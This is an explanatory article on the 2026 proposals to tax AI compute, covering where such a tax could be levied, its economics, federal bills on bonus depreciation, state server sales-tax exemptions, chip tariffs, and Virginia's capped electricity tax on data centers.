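# How a tax on AI compute would be levied: the proposals of 2026

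## What a compute tax is and how the 2026 debate began

A compute tax is a levy on the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nobody has a meter for AI computing itself, so the proposals would tax something close to it: chips, the electricity that data centers draw, data center revenue, or tokens, which are the small units of text or other data that AI models read and write and that their makers usually bill by. The proposed taxes therefore differ a good deal in who pays them and how easily a firm can avoid them.

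In the United States, mostly specialists discussed a compute tax until the spring of 2026. MIT's *What Is a ‘Compute Tax’ and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?* (2026) records that The Wall Street Journal ran an explainer under that headline on May 6. The Journal described two versions of the tax, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Companies that operate data centers would pay the first, while businesses and consumers would pay the second based on the number of tokens they used.

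Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020, supported the tax. He told the Journal that the biggest AI companies pay far too little compared with the wealth they are creating and absorbing, and he wanted the proceeds to go straight to ordinary people. Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, called it a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", a phrase the economist Brian Albrecht quotes with disapproval in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). Pascual Restrepo of Yale objected that drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection run on the same computing power, and warned that heavy taxation could push AI development overseas. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford preferred to repair the existing tax code, under which a company that employs people pays more tax in total than one that does the same business with machines. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favored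 a version of the tax in 2021 but has since changed his mind, according to the Journal's reporter Katie Bindley, whose account appears in MediaPost's *Will Advertisers Pay A Tax For Using AI?* (2026).

The most quoted remark came from Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, who said the idea had become "much more mainstream in the last three months". He was describing the debate rather than endorsing the tax, and he also told the Journal that a compute tax would raise only a little money. He was right about the timing. Bloomberg Government's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026), a Bloomberg editorial of April 29, already argued against taxes on AI services and investments. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reported that by May 18 both Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company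 Anthropic, and Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, had proposed taxing tokens. Steyer proposed a rate of "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data but did not specify the fraction. Congress had no AI tax bill before it at that point. Six weeks later, Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) listed progressive plans ranging from a token tax to an excise tax (a tax on one particular good or activity) on data centers' energy.

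The compute tax proposals descend from the robot tax that Microsoft founder Bill Gates suggested in a February 2017 interview with Quartz, *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*. He said the tax could slow automation for a while and fund other kinds of work. He reasoned that governments tax the income of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work, so they should tax the robot that takes over the job at a similar level (quoted in Morris 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*).

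### From the chip to the customer

Computing power changes hands several times before a user receives an AI model's answer, and a government could collect a compute tax at almost any of those transfers.

The chain starts with a chip maker such as Nvidia, which sells the specialized processors (GPUs) that do most AI work. Its customers are server buyers, above all the hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centers on the largest scale. The Tax Policy Center's *The Tax Code Already Has An AI Policy* names Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and puts their expected capital spending for 2026 at more than $800 billion. This sale is the first point where the government could collect, through a tax on equipment or a tariff on imported chips. Congress could also raise the cost of the purchase without a new tax by withdrawing bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct the full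 price of equipment in the year it starts to use it. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that a proposal of this kind by Senator Mark Warner would raise $29.9 billion over ten years.

The power supplier, usually a utility, comes next. It sells electricity to the data center operator and already meters that electricity for billing. Virginia chose to tax at this point in 2026. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the tax as the nation's first excise on data center electricity. Such a tax could miss power that an operator generates on site, because there may be no utility meter to read.

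The data center operator, often the same company that bought the servers, rents processors by the hour to cloud customers. A state or the federal government could take a percentage of the operator's receipts or tax the customer's cloud bill. With either tax, it is hard to separate AI from the many other things data centers do. A GPU can train a language model or render a video game. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen of Carnegie Mellon University ask whether the electricity used for an ordinary web search counts as AI-related when the search results later become training data.

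Some of the largest cloud customers are AI model providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which turn rented computing into a product they sell to business users, mostly by the token. A token tax would naturally apply to these sales. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) define their token tax as a surcharge at the point of sale, and see an advantage in taxing AI where people use it rather than where the servers are. The tax's main weakness is its reliance on token counts. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) note that each company defines its own tokens, so the same prompt can come to different totals on different models.

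The consumer comes last and either subscribes to a chatbot directly or buys something that a business user made with AI's help. A tax could apply only to this final sale, which is roughly what Korinek and his co-author Lee Lockwood recommend.

A tax levied further down this chain targets AI more specifically, but what it taxes is harder to measure. Chips and kilowatt-hours are physical and few companies handle them, but they also have uses other than AI. Tokens are clearly a product of AI, but the taxpayer defines what counts as one. Some firms also operate at several links in the chain. Alphabet, for example, designs AI chips, owns data centers, builds models and sells them to the public. When a company supplies itself, there may be no sale to tax.

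### The vocabulary of a tax

A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 72 million kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month. If the state charges one cent for each, the tax comes to $720,000. The tax base here is the kilowatt-hours, the quantity the state measures and applies the rate to.

The law might make the operator the legal taxpayer, the party that owes the money, but require the utility to collect the tax through its bill and send it to the state. Neither role determines who ultimately bears the tax, which economists call its incidence. If the operator can raise its prices enough to recover $500,000 from cloud customers, its owners bear only the remaining $220,000, and those customers may raise their own prices in turn. Politicians tend to blur this distinction. Steyer's campaign said that his token tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and "not consumers", which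 identifies the legal taxpayer, but consumers could still bear some of the tax through higher prices.

A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour is a per-unit tax, a fixed sum for each physical unit. A percentage tax is a share of the price. At a power price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 12.5% tax raises the same $720,000. If the price rises to 10 cents, the percentage tax raises $900,000, while the per-unit tax still raises $720,000. When a product's price is falling, a percentage tax raises less per unit, and a per-unit tax becomes a larger share of the price every year unless lawmakers cut it.

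Both of these are flow taxes, because they tax use over time. A stock tax falls on equipment that a firm owns or buys, for example at 2% of the value of its servers. An operator whose servers sit idle for a month owes the stock tax in full and almost none of the flow tax. Albrecht, who takes the distinction from Korinek and Lockwood, considers stock taxes the more common proposal, although by the summer of 2026 lawmakers were also proposing many flow taxes.

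Most of the economists' hostility to the idea concerns the remaining two terms, inputs and cascading. Computing power is largely a business input, which a firm buys to produce something else, and taxes on inputs tend to build up, or cascade. Suppose a 10% tax applies to every sale. An operator buys a chip for $100 and pays $110 with tax. It adds $90 of other costs and charges $200 for the computing, on which the customer pays another $20 in tax. The second tax falls on the chip again, and on the first tax as well. A rival that makes its own chips for $100 avoids the first $10, so it can charge $190 before tax and $209 after it, against the operator's $220, even though it is no more efficient. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, objects to this kind of hidden tax, which varies with the number of production stages and rewards firms for restructuring to avoid it.

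The objection is strong against a tax that applies at several stages of production at high rates. It is weaker against a small tax at a single stage, because no tax is charged on top of another, but the tax still adds to the cost of every product made with AI, and the buyer cannot see it.

### Three different purposes

Supporters of a compute tax want it for at least three reasons, and these do not point to the same tax.

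The first is revenue. The federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on work. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, puts the share at two-thirds, while *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), by Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, puts it at about three-quarters. The Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to bring in $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes $404 billion. If AI moves income from wages to profits, that income will be taxed more lightly. Some supporters have already proposed uses for the money, such as the mass employment program in The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), an op-ed that Representative Greg Casar of Texas published on his House website.

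The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes the tax, doubts that the hole in tax revenue will appear. Its paper *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) calculates that labor's share of national income, about 57%, would have to drop by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell. Over the past 73 years the decline has averaged about 0.1 percent a year. The calculation is a useful response to talk of imminent collapse, but it only addresses whether revenue would fall. Revenue can keep growing and still fall behind the economy, or behind what the government needs to spend on people who have lost their jobs. The historical average is also reassuring only to people who already think AI will resemble earlier technology, which is the point in dispute.

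The second purpose is to slow automation, either to give workers time to adjust or to keep firms from replacing them merely to save on tax. Economists disagree about whether a compute tax would do this, but the aim clearly conflicts with the first purpose. Gordon and Patel write in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, and that a tax that raises serious money probably does so because firms go on using AI much as before. A lawmaker can aim for some of each but cannot promise both in full from the same rate.

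The third and most concrete is charging for local costs. Data centers need electricity, and water for cooling, and their neighbors can end up paying for some of it. Faivre and Cen cite Ohio, where the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. Utilities also build for the demand they expect, and if a data center uses less than it asked for, they may recover the cost from other customers. Ohio's regulator has responded by making large data centers pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

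A tax for this purpose should be closely tied to the damage. A charge per kilowatt-hour encourages an operator to save power, while a charge on reserved capacity encourages it to forecast its demand honestly. A national token tax would do little of either, since a token carries no record of which grid was strained to produce it. The white paper on data center taxation that Senator Ron Wyden released through the Senate Finance Committee (2026) nonetheless cites higher energy prices, drained resources and "workforce upheaval" together as grounds for new revenue. Combining these grounds helps build a coalition, but it makes it harder to judge afterwards whether the tax has worked.

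### Which AI taxes are compute taxes

Many proposals for taxing AI would not tax compute. Ramzanali's October 2026 paper has the fullest list. It sorts 34 options into six groups by subject and notes who would pay, but does not recommend any in particular. When the options are sorted by what they would measure, as in the last two columns of the table, seven fall on compute.

| Group | Who pays | Falls on compute | Falls on something else |
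|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers (10 options) | Operators, owners, investors, cloud providers | Sales and use tax, electricity tax, gross receipts tax, cloud computing tax | Real property, emissions, water, a facility fee, loss of federal tax preferences, payments into the Universal Service Fund for telecommunications |
| Chips (2) | Data center operators, chip importers and exporters | Computer equipment tax, chip tariff or export fee | None |
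| Data (3) | Model makers, platforms, data brokers | None | Data, surveillance data, data brokers |
| AI companies and products (10) | AI companies, enterprise users | Token tax | AI revenue, digital services, surveillance advertising, digital goods, robot receipts, robotaxis, windfall profits, public ownership, AI personhood |
| Automation (4) | Employers | None | Robots, equal tax treatment of labor and capital, layoffs, displaced workers |
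| General reforms (5) | Businesses, investors, wealthy individuals, heirs | None | Value-added tax, corporate income, capital gains, wealth and inheritance, gains on small-company stock |

A few proposals are borderline compute taxes. The sales and use tax is included because it would fall mainly on servers, which many states now exempt. Withdrawing federal tax preferences would also make servers more expensive, but it requires no new measurement. An AI revenue tax resembles a token tax when customers pay by the token, but differs from it when they pay a flat subscription, because the provider then owes the same tax however much they use.

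Taxes on profits, ownership and layoffs are less like a compute tax. A windfall profits tax depends on what a company has left after its costs, so a firm could double its computing and owe nothing. A layoff tax is based on payroll. Equal treatment of labor and capital would end a tax advantage for capital. In an example from Wamhoff and colleagues, a business that spends $500,000 on a machine can deduct the whole sum at once, but if it spends the same amount on an employee over ten years, it must spread the deduction over those years. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* welcomed the June 18 introduction of Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which is not a compute tax either. The tax would be a one-time payment by the largest AI companies, made in their own stock, to give a public fund a 50% stake.

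One possible reason to tax compute as well as profits is that some AI companies have no profits to tax and others receive large tax breaks. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while five profitable companies that supply the infrastructure or distribute the products (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A tax on chips, power or tokens would collect from all of them now, whether or not they report a profit. It would also collect from a small firm that is losing money and has no prospect of a windfall.

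## Taxing chips and servers when they are bought

A compute tax would be easiest to administer as a tax on equipment purchases. Companies already report their servers to the federal tax authorities to deduct them, most states already tax retail sales, and customs already records imported chips. The main proposals would adjust one of these systems, so nobody would have to measure computing.

### What the immediate deduction is worth

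A company pays corporate tax on its profit, so its tax bill each year depends on when it may deduct the price of a server. The ordinary schedule spreads the deduction over five years. Bonus depreciation allows the full deduction in the first year, and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 made this permanent for property acquired after January 19, 2025. According to the Compute Law Blog, bonus depreciation covers GPUs, networking gear, power distribution and cooling equipment, with no cap.

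Suppose a profitable company buys $1 billion of servers. At the 21% corporate rate, the immediate deduction saves it $210 million in tax. The ordinary schedule saves the same amount, but over six tax years, because the tax code treats the servers as arriving halfway through the first year. The table discounts the later savings by 8% a year, a rough measure of what the company could have earned with the money.

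| Tax year | Share of price deducted | Tax saved ($ million) | Value at purchase ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.00% | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 32.00% | 67.2 | 62.2 |
| 3 | 19.20% | 40.3 | 34.6 |
| 4 | 11.52% | 24.2 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 11.52% | 24.2 | 17.8 |
| 6 | 5.76% | 12.1 | 8.2 |
| Total | 100% | 210.0 | 184.0 |

The delay costs the company $26 million, or 2.6% of the price. The cost would be 1.4% at a discount rate of 4%, and 3.6% at 12%. An explicit equipment tax would need a rate of about 3.3% to cost the company as much, because the company could deduct the tax. A company without profits loses less because it has no tax bill to reduce this year, so the change would hurt the profitable hyperscalers more than a loss-making AI company that owns its servers.

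### The Warner and Wyden proposals

U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, S. 5054, on July 21. It would deny bonus depreciation for any property used in an AI data center, defined as one that has at least one GPU and is at least 20% devoted to developing or operating AI. Lautz and colleagues point out that the bill does not specify how to measure the 20%. It could be a share of floor space, electricity or computing time, and a cloud company may not know what its customers are running.

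The GPU test looks easy to meet, but some data centers may be able to avoid it. The bill defines a GPU as a circuit designed to accelerate image rendering and graphics as well as parallel computation. Custom AI chips such as Google's TPUs are not designed for graphics, so on a literal reading a data center that used only these chips would keep the deduction.

An operator can also keep it by earning a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a private rating system for green buildings, or by meeting an equivalent standard that the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency may set. For the company in the example, the certificate would be worth $26 million, plus another $26 million each time it bought a further $1 billion of servers. Lautz and colleagues assume in their central estimate that 10% of the data centers otherwise covered would have a certificate, but the share could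 well be higher because the certificate would save operators so much money.

Warner's bill applies to property that goes into service after enactment, including new servers in old buildings. Unlike Warner's bill, the first half of Senator Wyden's August white paper, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, has no AI test and no exception for green buildings. It would also bar data centers from the tax advantages of Opportunity Zones (for investment in poorer areas) and real estate investment trusts. But it covers only new data centers, so replacement servers in an existing one might still qualify for the immediate deduction. The second half of the paper proposes an excise tax on data center receipts.

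Neither proposal would raise much in the long run. In the example, the Treasury collects $168 million more in the first year and gives all of it back over the next five. Lautz and colleagues estimate a similar pattern for Warner's bill, which would raise an extra $6.9 billion in 2027 and $3.7 billion in 2031, then lose small amounts from 2034. The losses depend partly on their assumption that the affected investment will grow by 20.5% a year through 2030 and then gradually fall back toward its 2027 share of computer and communications investment. If purchases kept growing, the extra tax on new servers would continue to exceed the deductions still due on old ones. Their estimates of the ten-year total range from $17.5 billion to $46.6 billion, depending mostly on how many data centers pass the AI test and how many get the certificate.

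### State sales tax on servers

A state that ends its sales tax exemption for servers can add more to their cost than Congress would by ending bonus depreciation. A 7% sales tax on $1 billion of servers comes to $70 million, or about $55 million after the company deducts it from its federal taxable income. That is roughly twice the $26 million that ending bonus depreciation would add in the example.

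In *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, Walczak (2026) counts 38 states where new data center equipment can be free of state sales tax. On his list, 33 exempt the equipment or refund the tax, and the other five have no general state sales tax. New York and West Virginia exempt every data center automatically, but most other states set conditions. Texas, for example, requires a single tenant with at least 100,000 square feet in one building, $200 million of investment and 20 well-paid jobs.

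The cost of these tax breaks has risen quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Boom Should Prompt States to Rein in Data Center Tax Losses* reports that the projected loss in Texas went from $157 million to over $1 billion in less than two years. Robinson (2026), in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, puts the cost at $1.6 billion a year in Virginia and, counting local taxes, $2.5 billion in Georgia in 2026. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities found in *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) that at least 14 states do not disclose what their data center subsidies cost. Figures like these usually assume that companies would have bought the same servers in the same state even with the tax, so a repeal would probably raise less.

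Legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to cut data center tax breaks, and eight states passed one. Only Maine repealed all of its subsidies. Alabama tightened its time limits and Oregon paused its subsidies for a study. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio suspended their states' programs, and Nebraska's governor closed the state's main business incentive program to data centers. Walczak also lists a moratorium in Arizona. Virginia kept its exemption and taxed data centers' electricity instead.

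Washington State has already ended its sales tax exemption for replacement servers, which the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the remaining exemption, for new data centers, which would raise a little over $25 million. Taxing replacements would raise more because servers don't last long. Walczak expects an advanced data center to replace its servers within three years, whereas factory machinery often lasts for decades, so a data center pays the same rate of sales tax far more often.

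Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, puts the increase in data center costs from repeal at upwards of 7%. In a Tax Foundation model that Walczak cites, a data center with $1 billion of capital investment, taxed at the average combined state and local rate, would pay $58.3 million in its first year, or 5.8% of the investment. After that it would pay an average of $9.7 million a year, or 29% of its profits. The model assumes profits of only $33 million a year, and the same tax would be a much smaller share of a more profitable data center's profits.

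### Subsidy or ordinary treatment

Opponents of these changes say the deduction and the exemptions are not favors. Lautz and colleagues want a neutral tax code, one that lets businesses recover the cost of their investments and then taxes the profits. In the $1 billion example, with an immediate deduction, the Treasury in effect pays 21% of the price of the servers and takes 21% of what they earn, so a purchase that made sense without the tax still makes sense with it. On the five-year schedule, the Treasury contributes only 18.4% and still takes 21%, so the servers have to earn about $1.033 billion in present value to break even, instead of $1 billion. A company will cancel purchases it expects to earn between those two amounts, and in this sense the tax falls on investment.

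The same reasoning answers the complaint by Wamhoff and his co-authors that a business deducts the cost of a machine at once but a worker's pay over ten years. The business also pays the worker over ten years, so it deducts both expenses when it pays them. The case for neutrality is weaker when a company borrows to buy the machine. It can then deduct the full price immediately and the interest on the loan as well, so the tax code subsidizes the purchase on net. Robinson notes that the 2025 law also made it easier to borrow heavily for data center construction.

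The argument over sales taxes is about what counts as a subsidy. In *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues that a generally available rule, such as an exemption for business inputs, is not a subsidy. By Walczak's count, 41 of the 45 states with a state sales tax automatically exempt manufacturing equipment. Texas forgoes $11.5 billion a year in tax on property used in manufacturing, with hardly any controversy.

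The comparison with factories is good, but most data center exemptions fail Michel's test because they are not generally available. In Texas, a hyperscaler with a large building to itself can avoid the tax, while a company that rents space to many small tenants has to pay it. Michel's distinction is a reason to exempt both. Walczak also says an automatic exemption would be better than the conditional ones.

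Supporters of repeal reply that the boom doesn't need the incentives. Wyden's staff write that hyperscalers are already spending freely, so the incentives are wasteful. Scott Lincicome, also of Cato, agrees at least about subsidies. Leddy quotes him in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* as predicting that the data centers "will be built without all the subsidies". However, TIME cites a 2022 University of Georgia study that attributed 90% of the state's data center activity to its tax incentive.

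These claims are compatible, because a tax break can determine where a company builds without determining whether it builds. If Georgia alone taxed servers, a company could build in Tennessee instead. To avoid a federal change, it would have to build abroad. The claim that the boom needs no help is therefore more convincing when applied to bonus depreciation than to one state's sales tax. The Tax Foundation's own model supports this conclusion, since it estimates that Warner's bill would shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run.

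### Tariffs and export fees

A tariff would tax chips at the border. On January 14, 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232, a law that permits tariffs on national security grounds. Whether the tariff covers a chip depends on the chip's performance and memory bandwidth, which in practice limits it to GPUs and other AI processors, as Pixel Magazine's *Tarifa dos EUA a chips mira IA mas ainda poupa data centres* (2026) explains. Chips are exempt if they are used for repairs, research, startups, the public sector, consumer electronics, civil industry or data centers.

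The last of these exempts most of the AI industry from the tariff. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the US almost untaxed in the first half of 2026.

The exemption may not last. A review that could remove it was due on July 1, but the administration had not published it by late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said the government wants a broad chip tariff, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, Law360 reported in *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

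On October 23 CCIA, a technology trade association, still treated a tariff on data centers as a prospect. Its paper *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) put the cost at about $180 billion a year. A 25% tariff on imports at the pace of early 2026 would raise only about $72 billion, so the estimate presumably assumes much larger purchases, a wider range of products or a higher rate. Even $72 billion would be ten times what Warner's bill would raise in its best year. As a lasting tax on AI, though, a tariff is weakened by its exemption for chips made in American factories, because one of its aims is to increase American production.

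An export fee applies to chips that leave the country. In 2025 the United States was charging 15% on sales of specific AI chips to China. A commentary in The Asset offered this charge as a model for taxing AI's inputs, while noting that it was technically an export control. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the legality of a general fee would be uncertain. Such a fee would also leave computing inside the United States untaxed.

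### Old servers and idle servers

A tax on purchases would not cover equipment that companies already own. A hyperscaler that bought $100 billion of chips the year before enactment would owe nothing on them, while a new competitor would pay on everything it installed. This advantage would fade as the old chips became obsolete, but the tax would also give their owner a reason to keep them longer. Older servers generally need more electricity for the same amount of computing, so the tax could worsen the local problems caused by data centers' electricity use.

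Like other stock taxes, purchase taxes fall equally on idle and busy servers. Suppose a purchase tax costs two companies $26 million each on $1 billion of servers, and one runs its servers 90% of the time and the other 30%. The second pays three times as much tax per hour of computing. Because running the servers more adds no tax, the tax would affect an employer's choice between an AI model and a worker for a task only if it had made computing scarcer and therefore more expensive.

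### Jones's proposal to tax chips for safety

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) give a long-run reason to tax hardware. In their model, once AI can do every essential task, chips and robots become the scarce input and their owners receive nearly all income. A tax on that income would keep its base, unlike a token tax, whose base would gradually disappear. But their tax applies to what the hardware earns each year, not to its purchase. They cite "Jones (2026)" for the idea of taxing AI chips specifically.

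The Stanford economist Chad Jones raises the tax as a closing question in the February slides for his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026): "Should we tax GPUs and use the revenue to subsidize safety?" He reasons that AI labs are racing one another and do not bear the full risk their systems create for everyone else, so they have too little incentive to spend on safety.

Jones supports the spending with a calculation. If avoiding one death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that sum would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. He compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the country gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. By these standards, $100 billion a year for AI safety, a third of 1% of GDP, looks modest. Jones adds that the simple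 version of the calculation leaves out how effective the spending would be.

This is a much better argument for the spending than for the tax. Buyers would pay the same tax on a GPU that forecasts the weather as on one that trains a dangerous model, and Congress could fund safety research from any other tax. The rate would also have to be high. Raising $100 billion from the largest hyperscalers would take about 12% of their expected capital spending for 2026, including buildings. That is nearly four times the 3.3% equipment tax that would match the loss of bonus depreciation.

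Albrecht applies the same economic principle and arrives at the opposite policy. If the government should tax activities that harm other people, it should subsidize those that benefit them, and he thinks chip production may qualify because manufacturers learn by producing, which makes chips cheaper for later buyers. Chip production could have both harms and benefits, so whether to tax or subsidize chips depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and on whether taxing all chips would do much to prevent it.

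## Taxing electricity: Virginia's data center tax and its federal counterparts

A tax on electricity, unlike a tax on chips, depends on how much an operator runs its servers. Virginia began taxing data centers this way on July 1, 2026, and two Democrats in Congress have proposed federal versions. Virginia's tax resulted from a budget dispute, which explains some features that would be odd in a tax meant to limit AI or electricity use.

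### How Virginia chose electricity

Since 2008 Virginia has exempted data centers' computer equipment from sales tax if the company invests $150 million and creates 50 jobs, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs* (Donnellan, 2026), an analysis for the data center research firm Uptime Institute, cites a state estimate that the exemption cost $1.94 billion in fiscal year 2025, on $33.2 billion of purchases. Donnellan warns that operators reported the figures themselves and that the total includes local taxes. Virginia Business reports that state finance staff forecast a lower cost of $1.3 billion for fiscal 2027, rising to as much as $1.79 billion by fiscal 2032.

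In February the Democrats who lead the two chambers split over the exemption. The Senate's budget committee wanted to end it on January 1, 2027, eight years early. Bloomberg Law's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) reported that the House wanted to extend it and attach new conditions. House Democrats and Governor Abigail Spanberger argued that ending it early would amount to breaking a contract, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. The regular session ended without a budget.

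On June 12, with less than three weeks until the budget deadline, the House proposed to keep the exemption, add no new charge and order a study. Four days later, the Senate committee also offered to keep the exemption, but in return for a fee on data centers' backup generators. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) reports rates of $35 to $45 per kilowatt of capacity and expected revenue of almost $1.8 billion over two years. The top rate would have applied to the oldest and dirtiest diesel engines, and a rate of $37 to generators running on natural gas, according to WYDaily (2026).

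Senator L. Louise Lucas, who chairs the committee, said the money would help mitigate the industry's environmental impact. The fee itself would probably have done little to reduce that impact. It was based on the capacity listed on a generator's permit, so an operator would have paid the same however often the generator ran. A site with 100 megawatts of generators would have owed $4.5 million at the top rate and still $3.5 million at the lowest. Don Slaiman of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, a union that wanted to keep the exemption, called the fee a "rose by any other name" and thought it could hurt the industry as much as repealing the exemption would.

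Within a week the negotiators replaced the fee with a tax on electricity, limited to $1.2 billion over two years. The legislature approved the tax on June 22 as part of the budget, which left out the environmental standards the House had wanted, according to News From The States (2026). Spanberger, who says she first proposed an energy tax in the spring, signed the budget on June 30.

TaxProf Blog describes the outcome as essentially what the industry's lobbyists had asked for, and the figures support that description. At the average rate implied by the state's estimate, an operator that buys $1 billion of servers avoids about $58 million in sales tax. A 100-megawatt data center would take six years to pay that much in electricity tax.

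### The terms of the tax

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), a section of the state budget, sets a tax of 1.1 cents on every kilowatt-hour that a data center consumes in a month. It lasts for two years, until July 1, 2028, and is added to an older state electricity tax of less than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for large users. Haner, in *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*, calculates that under the two taxes together, data centers will pay about 13 times as much electricity tax per kilowatt-hour as other large users. Sweden and Norway raised data centers' electricity taxes by ending a reduced rate, and Finland planned to move them from a reduced rate to its general rate in July 2026. Virginia's new tax, by contrast, applies to no other industry.

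The utility lists the tax as a separate line on the data center's bill and sends the money each month to the State Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator. When several companies share a building, the one responsible for the utility account owes the tax. That company can try to recover the money from its tenants, but Donnellan notes that it may need to revise its contracts and install separate meters first.

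Operators that generate their own power, for example with gas turbines or solar panels next to their servers, also owe the tax. They pay the commission directly each month and report their use every quarter to the Department of Environmental Quality, which must verify it with the commission. Measurement is weakest for self-generated power because the taxpayer supplies the initial figures.

The budget defines a data center as a facility whose main services are storing, managing and processing digital data, whether or not it runs AI. The definition also refers to electrical and cooling equipment with a capacity of at least one megawatt, and it excludes facilities whose primary function is to provide internet access or communications such as telephone service. A building full of servers for email or streaming video still owes 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia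 Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* therefore reads too much into the exclusion when it infers that the tax is aimed mainly at AI.

### The $600 million cap

A 100-megawatt data center running at full load all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours and owes about $9.6 million. At 90% of full load, which Donnellan uses in his example, it owes about $8.7 million.

An operator may get some of its tax back. The state can keep no more than $600 million in a fiscal year, an amount it collects when data centers use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours, or an average load of 6.23 gigawatts. Anything above that, minus the commission's administrative costs, goes into a separate fund. The commission refunds this money the following fiscal year, without interest, in proportion to the tax each operator paid. For example, if the state collected $650 million, a company that had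 paid 1% of the total would get back $500,000, less its share of the administrative costs.

Above the cap, the industry owes a fixed sum and each operator pays its share, so the final rate per kilowatt-hour falls as data centers use more electricity. The table excludes administrative costs.

| Electricity used by Virginia data centers (billion kWh a year) | Tax collected ($ million) | Refunds ($ million) | Final rate (cents per kWh) | Final tax on a 100-megawatt site ($ million) |
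|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 495 | 0 | 1.10 | 9.6 |
| 54.5 | 600 | 0 | 1.10 | 9.6 |
| 65 | 715 | 115 | 0.92 | 8.1 |
| 80 | 880 | 280 | 0.75 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 500 | 0.60 | 5.3 |

This weakens the incentive to save power. Suppose data centers use 80 billion kilowatt-hours and one company accounts for 30% of that. If the company saves a kilowatt-hour, its bill falls by 1.1 cents, but its refund also falls, so its final tax drops by only about half a cent, which its competitors pay instead. Power from an operator's own solar panels also counts toward the total. Once collections pass the cap, every solar kilowatt-hour that one company adds therefore reduces the tax on another company's electricity from coal or gas, a result Haner finds perverse.

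Observers disagree about what kind of tax this is. TaxProf Blog calls it a Pigouvian tax, one that makes a business pay for the harm it does to others, and considers electricity a reasonable proxy for that harm. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers point out that states generally don't cap taxes on cigarettes and alcohol, and conclude that Virginia wanted just enough money to balance its budget. The cap makes their reading more convincing, because electricity use beyond 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours would add to the strain on the grid without adding to the industry's total tax. The revenue also goes into the general fund, with none set aside for power lines or households' electricity bills.

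Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, worries that the revenue could give Virginia a stake in seeing more data centers built. The cap weakens this objection because, under the current rules, the state keeps nothing from growth beyond $600 million. But legislators could raise or remove the cap. Haner expects the state to become attached to the revenue and thinks the tax could grow after 2028, perhaps with a share for local governments.

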